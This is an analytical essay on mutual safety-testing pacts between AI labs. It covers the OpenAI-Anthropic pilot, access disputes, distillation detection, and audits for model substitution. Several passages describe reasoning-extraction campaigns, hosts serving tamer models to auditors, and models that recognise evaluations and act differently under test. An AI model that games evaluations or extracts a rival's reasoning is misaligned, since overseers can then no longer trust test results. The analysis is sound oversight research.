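OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have kept to their agreement, and they published results that favoured their competitor. This was real cooperation, but it is a weak test of reciprocity because both companies wanted to look responsible, both learned something, and neither had an obvious reason to cheat. If each gained at least as much from mutual cooperation (R) as from cheating while the other cooperated (T), they would have complied without any threat of losing future access.

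### Anthropic ends OpenAI's general access

On 1 August 2025, before the pilot's results were published, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. OpenAI had been connecting Claude to its internal tools and comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms of service. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was industry standard. She called the decision disappointing, given that OpenAI's interface remained available to Anthropic. Nulty said Anthropic would still give OpenAI access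 for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but the company did not explain to Wired how the new restriction would affect that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed less about what OpenAI had done than about its purpose. If an engineer gives Claude and an unreleased GPT model the same 500 programming tasks, the results serve as a benchmark, but they also show where the new model trails and what to work on next. A host state that cannot tell an embassy's reporting from espionage may expel a diplomat without proof. Anthropic's terms, which it had written itself, gave it a similar freedom to end OpenAI's access.

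If Anthropic's accusation was correct, the cutoff was a proportionate sanction. It removed the coding access that OpenAI had allegedly abused and kept, at least officially, the access for safety testing. A government does much the same when it stops buying another country's oil but leaves its embassy open. Anthropic could also reverse the decision easily, and it lost only a customer. A permanent ban on all access would have been a stronger threat, but it would also have ended the safety testing.

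OpenAI did not retaliate, so the punishment did not start the cycle of retaliation that Tit for Tat can produce. Wong's remark about OpenAI's open interface can be read as generosity or as a reminder that OpenAI could withdraw access. Anthropic's engineers apparently kept their access.

It is also plausible that Anthropic cut off OpenAI for commercial reasons, since GPT-5 was about to launch and Anthropic had an interest in not helping a competitor improve it. In June, Anthropic had sharply reduced the supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reported to be buying. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had not been accused of breaking any rule. Anthropic restricted its access because of what its future owner might do, so it did not need a breach to cut off OpenAI either.

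When the pilot's results came out, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access was unrelated to the joint tests. TechCrunch reported that the revoked access belonged to another team at OpenAI. Zaremba expected competition to stay fierce even as the companies' safety teams tried to work together.

Both companies had good reason to play down any connection, but the dates support Zaremba. The testing was over by the time of the cutoff, so only publication and any second round were still at risk, and publication went ahead within four weeks. The companies seem to have kept their commercial quarrel separate from their safety work, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a pact to survive ordinary competition. But it also means that Anthropic did not threaten to withdraw test access. Reciprocity in the diplomatic sense would require a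 developer to fear losing access for its tests, and OpenAI received an assurance that it would keep that access.

A second dispute over commercial access followed in August 2026. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had acquired Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that this gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the agreement allowed. Anthropic's own terms gave it broader grounds to drop Cursor, but it was adding capacity for Cursor instead. Anthropic had also been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months.

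*State of AI* connects those two facts, which is a reasonable inference. A developer that depends on a rival for something besides testing has more to lose from a quarrel, which raises the value of good relations (R−P) above the value of the testing itself. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving Cursor access for safety tests, so the episode shows only how such dependence might support a pact.

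### Musk's proposals for testing before release

Musk wanted rivals to go much further than the 2025 pilot. In an interview with The Economist published on 23 July 2026, he suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and give one another a week or two with each new model before its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted this to begin immediately. Under his proposal, the government would act only if a company raised a problem that the developer was not addressing. Musk argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release, and that competitors had an incentive to keep each other honest.

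Musk returned to the idea of mutual testing in mid-September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies run a shared "test harness", a common set of safety evaluations, on each other's systems. A Chinese press report, 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), adds that he thought the companies could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator.

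Musk was asking competitors to cooperate much more deeply than they already did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, lets companies share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that its members do not show each other unreleased models, and that Musk's company, xAI, did not belong to it.

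Access before release gives testers a chance to stop a dangerous launch, which the 2025 pilot did not offer, but it also exposes the host's launch plans. Two weeks is ten working days, half of what the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. That may be too short for a thorough safety test, but it is long enough for the testing developer to adjust its own launch date or a price in response.

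Musk is right that competitors have a motive to find real flaws, but they also have a motive to report doubtful ones, since even a short delay to a rival's launch can be worth a lot. Fear of retaliation might restrain them, because a company that raises a false alarm about a rival's model can expect one about its own. But the same fear could keep them quiet about genuine problems, and two developers with launches a month apart might find it convenient to pass each other's models.

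A shared harness would reduce both dangers because every company would run the same tests and could repeat the others' results. But it would lose some variety, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios in the pilot partly because they differed from its own. A shared harness could also grade results wrongly. In the pilot, mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader created most of an apparent gap between the companies' models. A similar mistake could start a serious dispute if a launch were at stake and there were two weeks to check. OpenAI said more standard tools would make future exchanges easier to run, so the best arrangement may be a common set of tests to which each company can add its own.

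Mutual testing also becomes more complicated as more companies join. Five American companies that all test one another form ten pairs, and adding three Chinese companies raises the total to 28. A larger group can punish a cheat more heavily, but only if its members trust the same evidence and are willing to act on it.

Mutual testing would be especially difficult between American and Chinese companies. In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff were sponsoring a bill to let AI companies share certain safety information, including information about attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Musk was proposing to admit as testers some of the companies that American developers wanted help guarding against. Experts also doubted that the American and Chinese presidents would reach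 a sweeping AI deal when they met the following week (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026), so the companies could not count on their governments to settle the matter first.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Most other executives who spoke that week were responding instead to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) collects their views. These views suggest who might join a testing pact, but in the statements below, no executive accepted or rejected Musk's plan.

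- Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, to develop and run tests related to national security.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make sure its own models were safe, and that it already had the incentive to do so.
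- Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the effort.

Amodei and Hassabis would both have someone other than a competitor do the testing. This avoids the conflict of interest, and as independent testing improves, a developer has less reason to accept a rival's testers. Zuckerberg's position is closer to deadlock, because if Meta believes it can ensure safety alone, it gains little from a pact and would lose little if one ended.

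Musk was selective about cooperation. He reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right", but 澎湃新闻 reports that he later limited his agreement to the claim that AI poses serious risks and did not endorse Amodei's whole plan for slowing and regulating it. He had told The Economist that he was willing to set aside his personal feud with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman if they had to talk. A sceptical rival might have preferred a more concrete gesture. The Tit for Tat strategy starts by cooperating, and xAI could have done the same by opening its next model to a competitor's testers before asking for anything in return.

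### The pact that OpenAI and Anthropic did not conclude

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had meanwhile come close to a much more modest formal agreement on mutual testing. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese financial news summary of the report, gives the main terms. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would test them for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each also promised not to retain the other's data.

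The last promise, to delete the other side's outputs, was meant to prevent a visitor breach. A tester that deletes a rival's outputs cannot later train a model on them, so the clause would lower T if both sides kept it. Audits of usage logs only partly solve the problem of checking that the other side has deleted anything. The restriction to commercial models protected launch plans and kept the exposure close to that of the 2025 pilot.

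But these limits also reduced the pact's value. In the earlier calculation, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-four chance of noticing a breach, cooperation held as long as the gain from cheating was no more than 2.25 times the pact's benefit per round. Shallow access can easily meet that condition because there is little to steal, but the pact may still not be worth negotiating. Suppose it is worth only 0.05 points a round to each company, because each can already buy and examine the other's products. At the same discount factor, all future rounds together are worth 0.05/0.1, or half a point. If negotiating would take lawyers' time and executives' attention worth one point, a sensible company would drop the idea even if it trusted its rival completely.

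The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their deal to test each other's AI is unconfirmed and comes from secondary coverage. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, attributes it to a summary on the podcast The AI Daily Brief, which said that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". The word "neared" in The Information's headline is consistent with that, but does not establish whether the companies ended the talks, let them lapse or postponed them. The headline on the Chinese summary describes the companies as still negotiating.

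In his article on the collapse, Ehsan suggests that each company feared exposing its weak points, helping the other to distill its models, and creating a written record of known risks that could be used against it in court. These are sensible worries about mutual testing in general, but the first two fit this contract less well, since a competitor could already buy the same models and look for their weak points, and the contract would have added a ban on keeping the answers. Ehsan offers these worries as his own analysis and does not report that either company gave them as reasons.

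On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so. He did not mention mutual testing in the remarks carried by Claims Journal. Spokespeople for the other two companies did not immediately respond.

### What the record contains

Only some of these events involve a promise that a developer could keep or break.

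| Event | Type | What it says about reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's public models, 2025 | Compliance | Little, because neither had much to gain by cheating |
| Anthropic ends OpenAI's general access to Claude, 2025 | Sanction for an alleged breach of commercial terms | A developer can punish a rival without ending safety tests |
| OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, 2026 | Commercial withdrawal | Nothing direct, since no testing was involved |
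| Musk proposes tests before release, 2026 | Proposal | Nothing yet, since nobody had promised anything |
| OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate a binding pact, 2026 | Reported failure to conclude | Rivals may not reach the point where enforcement matters |

The pact was abandoned before it was signed, so it does not show whether reciprocity would have worked. The threat of retaliation can keep two parties to an agreement, but it does not give them a reason to sign one. Similarly, if two governments never open embassies, we cannot tell from that how safe their ambassadors would have been.

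Sanctions are harder to judge from a single case. Anthropic penalised OpenAI for its use of a commercial product, under terms written for all its customers, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether OpenAI changed its behaviour as a result. No developer in these events lost test access for breaking a testing agreement, which is the case the diplomatic comparison is about.

Even the one clear example of compliance is clear only as far as the companies could observe. After the pilot, OpenAI could have kept Claude's answers and trained on them, and Anthropic could have done the same with the answers from OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that either did, but there would also be none if a breach had gone unnoticed.

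## Detecting misuse of access and weakened access

Embassy seizures and expulsions become public within hours, but a developer can't see a rival's tester keep its model's answers and train another model on them. The developer has only a log of questions it had agreed to answer. This breach is hidden, more like smuggling a gun in a diplomatic bag, so the threat of retaliation deters it only to the extent that it is likely to be detected.

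Elon Musk expects a high chance of catching companies that use his proposed mutual tests to steal from one another. Asked about this at the All-In Summit in September 2026, he said that the testing tools would leave records and that distillation should be easy to see in the logs, according to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (2026). Evidence from 2026 supports him on industrial-scale copying, but gives much less support for the smaller amounts that a pact partner would handle.

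### How a safety test can double as copying

Distillers particularly want answers that include the reasoning, because a model trained on them can learn the steps too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a distiller can ask for the reasoning directly, ask the model to criticise a line of reasoning, or have it grade another model's work and explain the grade. Each method also has innocent uses, so the Forum considers detection a significant technical challenge. Safety testers make the same requests to find out whether a model hides its intentions or grades dishonestly.

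Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes two cases of misuse that resemble red-team work. One AI company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. A red team checking the same safeguard might send similar requests. The Chinese company Zhipu turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises and collected a leading American model's solutions. Evaluators use similar exercises to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are.

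Anthropic caught such campaigns by looking across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Network addresses, payment methods and request metadata helped Anthropic work out who was behind the campaigns, and it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

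The February report covered three companies and 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven companies, including one campaign far larger than all the earlier ones combined.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
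| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

OpenAI's jailbreak test in the 2025 pilot used about 1,200 prompts, so anything like these volumes would stand out in a partner's logs. But nobody has established an amount below which copying is harmless. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges hardly touched. (Anthropic is an interested party here, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.)

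Gathering competitive intelligence takes even less access. After running a few hundred coding tasks, an engineer may remember one valuable finding that fits in a sentence, and no log will record whether the engineer repeated it to a colleague.

### What the host's records can show

Volume limits work better against a partner than against strangers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. That is fewer than OpenAI needed for its one jailbreak test, so a per-account limit high enough for a tester would hardly have slowed Alibaba. A pact partner signs in under its own name, so the host can cap its total. The cap reduces what a dishonest partner can gain, but it also reduces what an honest tester can find. It doesn't restrict what the tester does with the answers.

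Separate accounts for the pact let the host identify who is sending each query. If outsiders can reach the model only through these accounts, the host's logs will also be nearly complete. All the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted commercially available models, and Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. With a commercial model, a partner could use its test account only as agreed and collect answers elsewhere. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from outside vendors.

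An auditor reading the logs also needs to know what the tester was supposed to be doing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI red-teaming lacks the formal rules of engagement that security teams use. A pact's rules could list the subjects, the dates and the rough number of requests. The tester would then have to explain a thousand requests for mathematical proofs made during a test of bioweapons safeguards.

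However, a host that knows the tests in advance can prepare its model for them, so making a tester's misuse easier to catch can also make it easier for the host to cheat. The tester could avoid this by giving its plan to a third party, who would open it only after the tests.

A host's logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the host's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly promised in their unsigned contract not to retain each other's data, but neither could have confirmed from its own records that the other had complied. A certificate of deletion proves little, because the tester can sign one and still keep a copy of the data. An auditor inside the tester's company could check its storage and the data going into its next model, though this would be difficult if someone had rewritten the transcripts first. Testers also have a legitimate reason to keep some answers for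 a while, because they need them to defend findings that the host disputes.

Automatic defences catch more than a human auditor could, but they create new disputes. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the classifiers' false-positive rate as below 0.1%, and adds that customers can still have legitimate requests blocked and be charged for them.

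If that rate applies to each request, a tester who sends 20,000 legitimate ones could see up to 20 false flags. The number would probably be higher, because red-team prompts look more like extraction than ordinary traffic does. Partners would be wise to agree to ask questions after a flag and to treat only a pattern of flags as a breach. They also need a way to lift blocks quickly, since a tester whose requests stop working may conclude that the host is breaking its promise of access.

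### Whether the host serves the promised model

A tester will immediately notice some breaches by the host, such as opening accounts on 20 March when the contract promised access on 1 March, or forbidding a kind of test that the contract allows. The partners only need to have written down the dates and permitted tests. It is harder to notice that the host has altered the model or is withholding a stronger one.

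Companies sometimes serve a different model from the one they name. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using Claude to answer requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It also says DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic could detect this because the requests reached its own servers, but the customers couldn't see where their requests went.

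*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a check that customers can run themselves. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the promised model, and collects several answers from each. Models choose their words partly at random, so answers differ even when both sides run the same model. The test therefore compares whole collections of answers. It counts how often two answers have the same word or word fragment in the same position, and checks whether answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources. The tester can then shuffle the two collections together many times to see how big a gap chance alone would produce.

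Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models at a false-alarm rate of 1% and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

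One of their experiments is directly relevant to a host that prepares a tamer model for testers. They trained a small Llama model a little further on computer code, and the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time on passages from Wikipedia. Extra safety training might also make a model's output detectably different on unrelated subjects. If so, a tester could check for a substitute by asking harmless questions that wouldn't set off the host's filters.

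The main obstacle is getting a reference copy of the model. Llama's weights are public, but a developer won't give its own weights to a rival. For a commercial model, the partner could buy ordinary access and compare it with the test account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official interfaces as the reference for checking resellers, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. An unreleased model has no public version to compare against until launch, and by then the developer may have changed the model for legitimate reasons.

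A pass also proves less than a failure does, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. In a pact, a dishonest host could instead switch to a tamer model whenever a question touched on safety. A tester who sent only harmless comparison questions would then find nothing wrong.

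Honest hosts also complicate detection, because they run the same model in different configurations. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the promised model privately and measures how improbable each answer from the interface is under that model. After correcting for the interface's overall level of randomness, the auditor counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest interfaces at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also recalibrated a version of Gao and colleagues' test for the same range of honest configurations, and it never detected the substitution in the two settings where they compared the tests.

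This test needs the promised model's weights, so a rival could not run it on a closed model. Even with the weights, the test often missed its hardest case, the previous release of the same model, which it caught 33% of the time in one setting and never in another. A slightly tamer version of a rival's newest model might be just as hard to detect. The test also flagged one interface in 79% to 99% of audits because the interface added its own instructions to every conversation, as its documentation stated. A host that gives testers different standing instructions than it gives customers could appear to be cheating for the same reason, even if the pact requires the difference.

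Repeating a test before acting on it helps with chance errors. With 77.4% detection, 5% false alarms and the same illustrative payoffs as before, the expected loss from cheating at δ = 0.9 is about 9 points, against an ordinary gain of 2. If the partners act only when a second, independent test confirms the first, detection falls to about 60% and false alarms to 0.25%, but the expected loss rises to about 10.5 points because an honest developer now seldom loses the pact by mistake. Testing every week and acting on any one alarm would be a poor policy, since an honest host would have a 49% chance of at least one alarm in 13 weeks. A second test does not help when an honest difference in settings triggered the first alarm, because the difference will still be there.

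### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well for testers and badly for customers a month later because it detected the test, even if the host served exactly the model it promised. The tester might then wrongly suspect a substitution.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The study did not measure whether models act on the difference.

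The evidence is mixed on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Recognition may not have caused the difference, because an artificial-looking task could be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. In one episode, the model's reasoning included the observation that this was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but the model carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of test recognition.

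Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are more informative, but their results also conflict. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which Anthropic suppressed expressions of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had at most small effects on the answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the roughly 9% of transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness during one alignment evaluation (*The Evaluation Differential*, 2026) is a minimum estimate of how often it was aware.

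Recognition creates a problem for a pact even if it only sometimes matters. A host that has substituted a tamer model can blame the gap on recognition, and an honest host may be unable to prove that recognition is the real cause. If partners demand proof, they will let most cheats go, which lowers q, but if they punish every unexplained gap, they will often punish honest hosts, which raises the false-alarm rate f.

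*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A pact should let testers do the same without treating it as an accusation. The paper also describes a technical remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A rival restricted to questions and answers would have to ask the host to make this adjustment and trust that the host had done so.

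### Which breaches a partner can punish

Reciprocity can deter a breach if the partner is likely to notice it and can tell it apart from an accident. The table sorts the main breaches by these two conditions.

| Breach | What the partner can see | What could deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Late access, closed accounts or forbidden tests | The whole breach, at once | Reciprocity, if the terms are in writing |
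| Large-scale distillation through test accounts | Volume and repetition in the logs | Reciprocity |
| Training on a modest number of saved answers | Almost nothing | An inspector at the tester's company |
| Using test results to plan a competing product | Almost nothing | Shallower access |
| A clearly different commercial model on the test account | A gap between test and public answers | Reciprocity, after a second test |
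| A slightly tamer version of an unreleased model | Little before launch | An inspector or certified hardware |
| Keeping the strongest model back | Nothing until it launches or leaks | An inspector |

Some technical safeguards reduce the gain from an undetectable breach. For example, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training another model. But a pact that gives access to the raw chain of thought removes this protection.

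Other safeguards expose hidden breaches. Cai and colleagues see promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which program is running. A host could use one to certify that its test account and its public product run the same weights, without showing the weights to its rival. The host would have to install the system voluntarily, and the partners would have to agree on which settings the certificate covers. Mathematical proofs could in principle provide the same assurance on ordinary chips, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

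Even with certified hardware, a model could still recognise a test, and the host could have a stronger model that it had never mentioned. Somebody would have to look inside the company to find that model, which an embedded evaluator can do if the company grants enough access.

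## Short horizons and unequal positions in the AI race

A developer that catches its rival cheating can punish it only if the rival still wants something from the pact. When Britain and Russia expelled each other's diplomats in 2018, both could expect to be dealing with each other for decades. Iran's leaders in 1979 cared much less about future relations with Washington, and the threat of losing those relations did little to restrain them. An AI developer has more reason than most states to think a relationship will be short, and it may also be giving its partner more than it gets back.

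### What could end the relationship

The most worrying possibility is that one developer wins the race. A company far enough ahead no longer needs its rivals' testers, and the rivals may be unable to retaliate. The prospect of winning also makes cheating more tempting, because a stolen technique could decide the race. A developer that expects the race to be decided soon has little reason to preserve a pact for its future benefits.

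The table uses the earlier calculation to give a rough estimate of the highest yearly risk of ending that a pact can tolerate. It assumes the same illustrative payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and one exchange of tests per quarter.

| Chance of noticing a breach | Highest yearly chance of an ending that the pact survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 90% |
| 0.5 | about 70% |
| 0.25 | about 38% |

A developer that sees a 50% chance of someone winning the race within a year would therefore still keep its promises if half of all breaches were detected, but not if only a quarter were. These figures assume that the temptation to break a promise stays constant, although it would probably grow as the race neared its end.

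A takeover could end a pact too. In both the Cursor and Windsurf disputes over coding tools, a change of owner, or the expectation of one, was enough to damage the relationship, though neither dispute involved a testing agreement.

Selling shares to the public is different because the company continues to compete with the same rivals. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that OpenAI planned to follow in 2027. The danger is mostly in the weeks before the sale, when a developer has an unusually strong motive to keep a rival's testers from finding something embarrassing. Afterwards, a scandal would hurt its share price, which gives it a new reason to behave well.

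Governments might also make the pact redundant. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. A developer that expects official testing loses less if its rivals stop testing its models. But companies that answer to the same regulator for years will deal with each other for longer, which could help the pact last. The pact would be less likely to survive outright state control of a developer, because officials might exclude competitors' testers to protect secrets.

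### Why the horizon may be longer than it looks

Nobody has led for long since early 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

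Those counts are for models, and sometimes a company's new model takes the lead from its own older one. The website Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes of lead between companies, which is still roughly one a quarter since GPT-4 lost the lead.

The autumn of 2026 fits the pattern. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in late October, and that Google's Gemini was closer to the front than at any time since February. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. By 26 November, Parekh put OpenAI's best public model level with it. On a different index, Google was first in the first week of November, with 60 points to Anthropic's 59, according to Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement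 ne suffit plus*.

These gaps are small. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals around seven weeks of progress. A developer with such a lead should expect to want its rivals' tests again soon.

But public scores cover only public models. Parekh describes a chart in which OpenAI tracks how well its models predict text, including an unreleased one that already beats GPT-6.2 Astra. By his reading, the improvement in 2026 was about five times that of the previous three years combined. If progress has sped up that much, a seven-week lead now represents far more capability than it did in 2024, and past turnover is a weaker guide because the lead could keep changing hands every few weeks and then abruptly stop.

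Rivals in the pact also compete for the same customers and sometimes supply each other, so a developer that cheated could lose business as well as test access. This deters cheating only if its partner is willing to link business dealings to the pact, which OpenAI and Anthropic were careful not to do in 2025.

Reputation should outlast any single agreement. A developer caught using safety tests to copy a rival would have to explain itself to customers who trust it with their data, researchers it wants to hire and governments deciding how to regulate it. Even a company about to win the race needs all three groups. But outsiders would have to believe the accusation, and they may doubt a competitor whose evidence is a confidential log file.

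The evidence so far suggests that the ending risk is moderate. But a pact depends on what each developer's leaders believe, and a chief executive who privately expects to win next spring will act on that belief whatever the index shows.

### When the ending would hurt both sides

The effect is different when both developers fear the ending and can help prevent it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at its own steady rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

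The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety progress, where 1 is full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, λ.

- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- If λ is above (1−g)α, mutual racing at full speed is no longer stable, and a slowdown is.
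- Between those values, either can happen.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, both firms would do better under a joint slowdown. But if a firm with a slight lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it also races. Slowing down makes sense for each firm only if it expects the other to respond.

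A fixed chance that the relationship will end weakens promises between developers, but a chance of shared disaster that rises with racing can strengthen them, because developers protect their own future by holding back. A developer's behaviour may therefore depend on whether it is thinking about winning or about an accident that would ruin everybody.

Secrecy narrows the range of conditions in which restraint works. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger secret lead before the other reacts, so at intermediate risk firms sustain the slowdown only if the delay is short enough. Access to unreleased models would shorten the delay, but the contract that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly discussed in 2026 covered only commercial models, so it would have done little to shorten it.

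The model concerns how fast firms develop AI, so applying it to testing takes an extra step. It also assumes both firms know how large the danger is. Real developers disagree about that, and one that thinks the risk is small will see little reason to slow down or let anyone else test its systems.

### What the leader and the follower have to lose

Even if two developers promise each other identical accounts for the same number of days, the leader is more exposed because its model is more worth copying.

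Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. A follower that closed even part of that gap by copying the leader would save months of work. A leader that copied the follower would mostly gain abilities it already had, unless the follower had found a cheaper or cleverer method.

The leader could also lose commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that models with downloadable weights would destroy the leading companies' profit margins if they stayed close enough at a fraction of the price. The paper is about ordinary competition, but a pact that helped a follower keep up would add to the same pressure.

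The two companies' threats to withdraw access are also unequal. A follower caught cheating loses access to the best model available, which may be a serious loss. A leader that breaks the agreement loses only the help of a weaker company's testers, so it could open accounts late or provide a tamer model without much concern that the follower might leave. But a company with a mediocre model can still have good testers, and a leader that values their findings has more to lose than the model rankings suggest.

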